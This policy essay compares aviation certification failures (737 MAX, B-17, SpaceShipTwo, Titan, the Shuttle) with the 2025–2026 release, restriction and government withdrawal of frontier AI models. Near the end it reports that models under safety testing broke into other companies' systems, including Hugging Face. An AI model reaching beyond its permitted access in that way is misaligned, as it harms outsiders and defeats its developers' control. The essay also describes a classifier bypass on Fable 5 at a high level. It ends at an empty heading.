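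The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyze how they interacted across the whole airplane. On the MAX, new engines altered the handling, software compensated for this, and pilots had to compensate if the software failed. Decades of service under an old certificate are better evidence of safety than any test program, but only for the parts of the design that stay the same.

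### What Boeing assumed and did not disclose

A manufacturer that underestimates the severity of a failure also sets too low a standard of reliability. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. At the rate the FAA accepts for major failures, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes each flying 4,000 hours a year could have 40 such failures a year. The ban on single points of failure applies only to the catastrophic class, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

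The classification depended on pilots reacting quickly. Malaysiakini reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in three seconds, while the crews of the Lion Air accident flight and the flight before it took about eight. Boeing had evidence against this assumption from a simulator test in November 2012, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic." At least four Boeing employees who were also authorized to act for the FAA knew about this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and the law did not require them to.

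Boeing had a financial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, emphasizing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact."

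In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a stronger version of MCAS that also worked at low speed. It could move the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

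The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told committee staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

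### What the FAA could see

The FAA had delegated a high proportion of the MAX's compliance findings to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider this unsafe in itself. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of specialists, and the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing was testing it adequately. The FAA also relied largely on Boeing to identify which questions were novel enough for the agency to decide itself.

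In 2015, one of Boeing's delegated employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, another raised the risks of bad sensor data and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed the concerns and the FAA did not hear of them. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure."

Many of the airplanes also did not match the approved design. The design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on airplanes with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and kept delivering airplanes. The FAA said the safety rules did not require the alert, but once Boeing had put it in the approved design, every MAX had to have a working one.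 The airplanes without one had standard airworthiness certificates, even though matching the approved design is one of the two conditions for that certificate.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered operators to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the airplane three days after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada. The type certificate remained valid because the FAA grounded the airplane with an emergency order prohibiting flights, which it lifted in November 2020.

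By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. The FAA (2021) had identified reliance on one sensor and repeated activation as safety issues in its review of the redesign. Pilots now need simulator training.

The House committee's staff took the crashes of the 737 MAX, a "compliant airplane," as proof that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The technical review concluded more mildly that meeting every applicable rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. It also asked the FAA to recheck the MAX against three rules, so whether the aircraft complied was still in question. The FAA could already reject a design for an unsafe feature that the rules did not cover, but it could not use that power on a feature it did not understand.

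### The 2020 law and the MAX in 2026

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. Besides requiring the FAA to approve individual members of manufacturers' delegated units, the act made several changes that correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

- Manufacturers of airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
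- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.
- Managers may not interfere with employees who act for the FAA.
- From December 27, 2022, the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system.

The last requirement would have applied to the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting approval. Just as the deadline arrived, Congress exempted designs whose makers had applied for approval before the 2020 act. In return, it required a better way to check angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, first on the MAX 10 and later on every MAX in service. The exemption avoided cockpit differences within the MAX family, which could have created risks, but it also let Boeing keep an exception that investigators had criticized.

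The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which started the timetable for those changes across the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). It had already approved the MAX 7. Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, expected the Canadian airline WestJet to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027.

Boeing has also regained some of its delegated authority. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that the company could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. This authority covers the final check of each airplane, so it does not let Boeing approve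 its own designs.

A final inspection can miss defects even when the FAA performs it. The FAA was still issuing the certificates for new MAX airplanes when Alaska Airlines received the 737-9 that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. The inspection before delivery had not revealed that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. By then, a finished cabin wall covered the place where they belonged. The FAA now hopes that less paperwork at the end of the line will let its inspectors look for defects earlier in production.

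### A wartime bomber with paying passengers

On October 2, 2019, a Boeing B-17 bomber built in 1944 crashed while trying to return to Bradley International Airport in Connecticut. Both pilots and five of the ten passengers died. The passengers who died had paid $450 each, according to WBUR (2021). The airplane had only a limited certificate, but its operator, the nonprofit Collings Foundation, had sold rides since 1996 under an FAA exemption for historic aircraft.

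A person quoted by WBUR (2019) said that in his experience the foundation briefed passengers on the risks. But according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, several survivors said the briefing before the fatal flight covered the tour and practical arrangements but not seat belts, exits or emergency equipment. The crew member who gave the briefing remembered covering the belts and exits.

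One engine lost power after takeoff and the pilot shut it down. Another engine on the same wing was also losing power because of worn spark plugs. The pilot then flew too slowly and lowered the landing gear too early, and the airplane hit the approach lights about 1,000 feet short of the runway. He was also the foundation's director of maintenance, responsible for the engines during a tour that lasted ten months of the year, and no one else routinely checked his work.

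The exemption required the foundation to maintain a program for managing safety risks. The foundation had a manual and a safety officer, but the officer was a part-time volunteer, and pilots discussed problems with the chief pilot without filing reports. The FAA's local office never reviewed the manual. The inspector assigned to answer the foundation's questions died in 2017, and the office did not replace him. The foundation's staff wrote to a general email address, received no answer to several messages, and gave up. In March 2018 the FAA renewed the exemption for another two years.

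The NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's handling of the airplane and listed poor maintenance, an ineffective safety program and inadequate FAA oversight as contributing causes. The FAA withdrew the exemption in March 2020 because the foundation was not meeting its conditions. It later told its inspectors to audit every operator with a similar exemption by the end of 2021. In February 2021, 20 operators held such exemptions, covering 87 aircraft. The NTSB also asked for national safety standards for this kind of paid flying, which would make it less reliant on conditions in individual exemption letters.

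### SpaceShipTwo in testing

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane designed to carry tourists to the edge of space. On October 31, 2014, it broke apart over California during a powered test flight, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. Its builder, Scaled Composites, was flying it under an FAA experimental permit. No passengers were on board, although about 700 people had paid for or put down deposits on seats costing up to $250,000.

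The tail could rotate upward to slow the craft on reentry, and a lock held it in place during the climb. The copilot released the lock at about 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of waiting until 1.4. The air then forced the tail up and tore the craft apart. The NTSB blamed the company for failing to protect against a single human error that could destroy the craft.

The permit rules required a hazard analysis that covered human error. After renewing the permit in 2013, FAA staff realized that the company's analysis was inadequate. The agency then waived the requirement, although the company had not asked it to, partly because it believed other restrictions would protect people on the ground. Some FAA evaluators told investigators that managers had pressed them to finish reviews within the 120-day limit and had dropped technical questions not directly linked to public safety.

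After the accident, Virgin Galactic, the company that planned to sell the flights, added a device to stop pilots from releasing the lock too early. The NTSB asked the FAA for better guidance on human error and closer contact between FAA technical staff and applicants. The permit's ban on paying passengers protected customers, since the fatal weakness was discovered before any of them flew, but it did not protect the test crew.

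### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate, an American company, called its submersible *Titan* experimental, but no authority had given it that status. *Titan* imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic* in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's chief executive. The hull was mainly carbon fiber, an unusual material for such depths. According to PortNews, investigators found that nobody had certified the hull, that outdoor storage had probably weakened it, and that the company had not investigated signs of structural trouble from earlier dives.

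American law sets safety rules for small vessels that carry paying passengers. OceanGate charged up to $250,000 for a place but called its customers "mission specialists" and presented the dives as ocean research. The Coast Guard concluded that the company did this to avoid the passenger rules (Salina Post, 2025). Former participants and employees told investigators that people had come for the ride. In 2017, a Coast Guard Reserve officer had warned Rush about the classification.

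The customers signed a waiver that described the craft as experimental, warned of possible death and acknowledged that no regulator had approved it. The waiver was similar in form to the notice that space tourists receive, but OceanGate also gave customers reasons to discount it. 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* reports that the Coast Guard found Rush had created a "false sense of safety" by overstating the safety margins and misleading people about the testing. Regulators have little reason to refrain from intervening when customers' consent is based on false information.

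The Coast Guard's investigators published their findings in August 2025 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Their 17 recommendations included tighter limits on designating submersibles as research vessels and federal requirements for all American submersibles on commercial or scientific dives. They also criticized the slow handling of a former employee's 2018 complaint to federal workplace-safety officials, made five years before the Titan imploded.

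### The Space Shuttle

NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational in July 1982, after four flights. It had designed and flown the Shuttle itself, and no outside body had to certify it. The change of status encouraged people to treat flights as routine, and the crew of *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, included a schoolteacher. Managers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. *Columbia* was lost in 2003 on the program's 113th flight, and all seven of its crew died, as *Challenger*'s seven had. The *Columbia* investigators described the Shuttle as "an aging system but still developmental in character." They recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority within the agency, and that it recertify the Shuttle before flying it beyond 2010.

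### Different failures and a biased sample

These failures call for different remedies. The FAA certified the MAX when it should not have, because it lacked important information and accepted a poor assumption. Better disclosure would have helped. The B-17's exemption was reasonable in principle, but the rides had become a regular business and nobody was checking whether the exemption's conditions were met. More disclosure would have achieved little if the FAA did not read what it received. OceanGate avoided review by choosing a label for its customers, which is harder to do when the law depends on whether they pay. NASA itself decided the Shuttle's status, so an outside reviewer could have made a difference.

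Of these cases, NASA's is closest to that of a developer that decides for itself when an AI model is ready for general release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites other industries' poor experience with companies "grading their own homework" as a reason to bring in outside auditors. The MAX shows that an outside certifier is not enough if it depends on the company's account of what is new. The paper also calls for audit findings to lapse when an important assumption stops being true. Such a rule would have been useful in March 2016, when Boeing strengthened MCAS but left its earlier analysis in place.

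Case reports cannot show how often certification fails, because they leave out the accidents it prevents. They also leave out the prototypes that companies abandoned after a bad test and the designs they changed because an FAA engineer objected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA's certification process but also credited it with a major part in the airlines' very good safety record. The FAA had used delegation and amended certificates for many of the airplanes behind that record.

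Investigators also read the emails knowing about the crashes. It is troubling that 39% of Boeing's delegated employees perceived undue pressure, but it is hard to know how much that pressure contributed to the crashes without the same survey from a program that produced a safe airplane.

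## How frontier AI models were released, restricted and withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, American AI developers decided for themselves when a model was ready for the public, as NASA had done with the Space Shuttle. By the summer of 2026, the U.S. government had forced one leading model off the market and delayed the release of another, though Congress had passed no law in that time requiring anyone's approval for a release.

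### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and labeled it experimental. The company called the model its most capable so far and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." Google did not publish a model card.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed the promises that the missing report seemed to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. These reports were supposed to cover safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

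On April 2, Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." It published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. In May it said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model family, and a longer report appeared in late June. Google thus tied full disclosure to the final version, although the public had been using an unfinished version since March.

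The operator of an experimental aircraft must tell everyone on board that it is experimental, and usually cannot carry paying passengers. Google's "experimental" label did not restrict access, and the company disclosed less while the label applied.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust." *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also complained that the first model card included little about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies had taken part. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish evaluations on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their tests. Google replied that it stood by its testing and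 reporting and was keeping its commitments. It added that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google did not answer when reporters asked in April whether government bodies had taken part.

The lawmakers had the better argument about timing, because the White House pledge covered public releases, and a model that anyone can use is public whatever its maker calls it. But the pledges seem to have set no deadline for the reports, so Google could say it had kept its word, though late.

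OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model." A developer could therefore postpone a report by calling a model a preview, or avoid one by saying the model was not frontier. An applicant for an experimental certificate also chooses a purpose from a list, but an FAA inspector has to agree that the purpose fits.

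### A preview that customers paid for

Anthropic was more restrictive in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead offered a "gated research preview" to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. It later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

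Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview was closer to a provisional certificate than to the experimental certificate for research and development that the phrase "research preview" suggests. Participants used the model for real security work on systems that people depend on, and Anthropic charged for it, although it also promised up to $100 million in credits. Unlike with a provisional certificate, Anthropic alone chose the participants and decided that a wider release had to wait until it had developed safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

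Government testing still depended on agreements between officials and companies. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their most advanced models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported.

### The June 2 order

President Trump was about to sign an executive order on advanced AI in late May, and the White House had invited company executives to the ceremony. He abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The version he signed on June 2 was nearly identical. One change cut the maximum time for the government to examine a model from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

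The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities, along with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

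- ask the government whether a model still in development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The order places the 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners," though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order therefore implies three stages, with government review first, then a limited preview, then general release. It does not specify what a developer may or may not do at each stage, whereas setting such terms is the main purpose of a certificate in aviation.

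Trump's order also says that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority to require a license, but they keep any powers they already had under other laws. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 60 days instead of 30 could not sue under it.

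### One model under two names

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a single model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, went only to participants in Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had at first judged this kind of model too dangerous to release.

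Anthropic said its safeguards were now good enough. The main new ones were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough that they also caught some harmless requests. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers, including the British institute, had tried to defeat the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic warned that it probably could not stop every attempt.

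Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, so a single regulatory status for the weights would not have been enough. Anthropic considered the model fit for the public when combined with its classifiers and monitoring. Aviation has a limited parallel in experimental aircraft whose configuration changes with their purpose. But a pilot knows when they are flying with a required system switched off, whereas Fable's safeguards had to work against users who were trying to get around them. A user who succeeded would gain access to part of the restricted product.

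### Offline after three days

Researchers at Amazon did this, at least to some extent, by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers alerted U.S. officials (eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Politico reported that officials also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

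At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

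In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm also warned companies to check their own software, because an internal tool might be sending requests to Fable without its users knowing.

The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic answered that the bypass technique was narrow, that the flaws found with it were minor and already known, and that other available models could find them too. It said the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything.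 The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

Some observers suspected another motive for the June directive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery." Others thought Anthropic had provoked it. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

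Export controls were a poor fit for the stated problem, because the bypass, if dangerous, was also dangerous in the hands of an American criminal, whom the directive did not mention. Unlike an airworthiness directive, the letter to Anthropic apparently specified neither the unsafe condition nor a remedy, so the company had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government.

Acting quickly on incomplete evidence was easier to defend. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, and a second one followed. A regulator that waits for proof of harm will sometimes act too late, and a temporary suspension can be a reasonable precaution even if the danger later turns out to be small. But a company subject to an emergency order needs a way to see the evidence and contest it soon afterward, and Anthropic had no established procedure for doing so.

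The withdrawal took effect worldwide within hours, faster than any airline fleet could be repaired, because Anthropic ran the model on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If the company had published the weights on June 9, the directive three days later could not have withdrawn the model from people who had already downloaded it.

### The terms of return

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The version with more safeguards than Mythos 5 remained unavailable for the next few days. The government evidently cared about who the users were as well as what the model could do for them.

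It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had disabled it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the model had to go offline before Anthropic improved them.

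Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, because neither companies nor governments had one when the dispute began.

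Fable 5 returned under the same name but slightly changed. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interrupted more ordinary programming work. Some users said basic biology questions had also become harder to ask, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An aircraft maker that makes a major change has to show that the altered design still complies. The change to Fable 5 followed private talks, and nobody published a standard that the altered model had met.

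### GPT-5.6 and the government's customer list

On June 26, the day the government let Mythos 5 return, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models: Sol (the most capable), Terra and the cheaper Luna. OpenAI had planned to open them to everyone, but it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government."

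Reports suggest some government pressure on OpenAI. The White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity took part in the discussions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Techopedia repeats a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Altman used the words "Bad news" when he announced the limited preview on social media.

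OpenAI told reporters that it sent the government names of customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The approved customers paid for what they used. OpenAI's own rules did not require this treatment for Sol, because the company had found that the model stayed below its threshold for critical cyber risk. The preview also covered Terra, which OpenAI described as comparable to GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. A formal rule would have had to specify whether approval of a model family depends on its strongest model.

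The company complied but objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else who needed them. The company hoped complying would lead to a quicker general release and a repeatable process for later models.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9 (Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*), 13 days after the preview began.

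### Was this a licensing system?

A White House official told Axios that no government permission "is required or granted" for AI releases, and that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." About a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

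These statements are easier to reconcile in law than in practice. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to wait. But the government's request came within two weeks of its main competitor losing its best product overnight, and OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. Officials decided what requirements a model had to meet, who got early access and when everyone else could use it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, made much the same charge from the other side of politics.

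That description fits what happened in June and July. But the system lacked most of what makes a license useful to the applicant. An aircraft maker agrees on the certification basis with the FAA near the start, so it knows years in advance what it will have to show. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up what test its model had to pass, when officials had to decide, or where to appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that, before an election, an administration could secretly name its own party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other party's.

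The security argument for intervening was still serious. Both companies advertised large gains in hacking ability. A developer can switch off a model it runs itself, but that does not undo break-ins already carried out with it. A few weeks' delay does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic itself justified restricting Mythos Preview as a way to give defenders a head start. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

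So the decisions may have been right even though the process was bad. The process still matters, because a developer can only design a model to meet a requirement it knows about, and outsiders cannot tell a cautious decision from a vindictive one without seeing the evidence or the standard.

### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline that Trump had set in June fell at the beginning of August. On August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies. They planned to give the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Although the tests and the threshold were classified, The Next Web pointed out that the framework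 itself was not, so secrecy law did not prevent the White House from publishing it.

People briefed on the meetings described the framework's main points in another *Scoop* (2026) by Axios. A covered model is closed (its developer does not publish the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, records who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Several officials from different parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

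The limit on employees' access is the part that most resembles an operating limitation on an experimental aircraft. It would restrict what a company does with its own unreleased model, which neither of the June interventions was designed to do. But the limit seems to last only for the review, so a company could use a model internally for months before submitting it.

The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, so a check before release would be most valuable for open models. The framework reportedly adds that it does not restrict open models after release. One practical excuse is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to the US government. But American companies that publish weights were not sure the exclusion benefited them.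 Some worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved," according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Secrecy also undermined the framework's purpose, because companies that officials had not briefed might never volunteer for a review they knew little about (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies can read it. The government had a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the list of reviewers.

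A month later, participants still did not know which models were covered. One source told Axios in September that the government was more or less telling companies, "you know what I mean." Companies also had no agreed way to report serious incidents to the public.

### The September accord

On September 29, the White House published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

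The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, but the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The companies also set January dates for internal control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, December 6, 2026).

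A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also have to hire auditors before the first standards are due. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but has no common standard to compare those rules with. The deadlines concern how a company organizes its safety work, and do not make any model's release depend on the auditor's findings.

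### Models the public did not get

A developer can also decide on its own to hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept its most capable model off general sale from April until June, when it judged that the safeguards on Fable 5 were good enough.

This is evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a product launch for safety without a government order. Outsiders tested the safeguards, but Anthropic decided for itself when it had met its own condition. If it had released the model in April anyway, no American regulator would have had a clear legal duty to stop it, and the public might never have learned how close the decision was.

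Developers can use a model internally while holding it back from the public. Anthropic's protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold before the company announced the model. Nolan noted in August that critics have called internal deployment a blind spot in many proposals for governing AI.

Testing a model can also harm outsiders. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one or more of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. In OpenAI's case, an unreleased model took part in the breach of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The aviation rules assume that a prototype endangers few people if it flies over empty country. A model under test can reach strangers through the internet if the developer or a contractor sets up the test incorrectly, so leaving it unreleased protects outsiders much less than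 keeping a prototype over empty country does.

### What the labels meant

Anthropic has since made restricted access to Mythos a regular product. It introduced Mythos 5.2 in November, and security teams and life scientists can get access by applying through the company's verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use the same underlying model, with more safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

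| Model and status | Who decided | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental," March 2025 | Google | The public | Free and paid access |
| Mythos Preview, "gated research preview," April 2026 | Anthropic | Participants in Project Glasswing | $25 / $125, partly covered by credits |
| Fable 5, general release, June 2026 | Anthropic, until the Commerce Department intervened | The public | $10 / $50 |
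| Mythos 5, restricted release, June 2026 | Anthropic, in consultation with the government | Participants in Project Glasswing | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "limited preview," June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Partners whose names the government had seen | $5 / $30 |
| Mythos 5.2, verified access, November 2026 | Anthropic | Vetted security and life-science organizations | From $8 / $40 |

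Payment does not separate these categories as it does in aviation. Companies sold access to models they called previews, and by June Anthropic was charging the same for its restricted model as for its public one. A restricted model may also be as finished as a public one. An experimental aircraft faces limits because nobody has yet shown that it is safe, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because tests had shown how capable it was. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect strangers whose computers someone might attack, rather than its customers.

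Developers have thus already built the practical tools that a formal line would need. They can give different users different versions of a model, verify some users' identities, and withdraw a model within hours if they host it. But the categories have no agreed meaning. Each developer defines "experimental," "preview" and "general release" for itself, and can change the definitions or move a model between categories without anyone's approval. The government's term, "covered frontier model," depends on a classified threshold. In the 1930s, anyone at an airfield could tell from an X on an airplane's wing that it could not carry passengers. Readers can learn very little from the label "preview" about what an AI model's developer has shown, or what the law allows people to do with the model.

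## What tests of an AI model can establish

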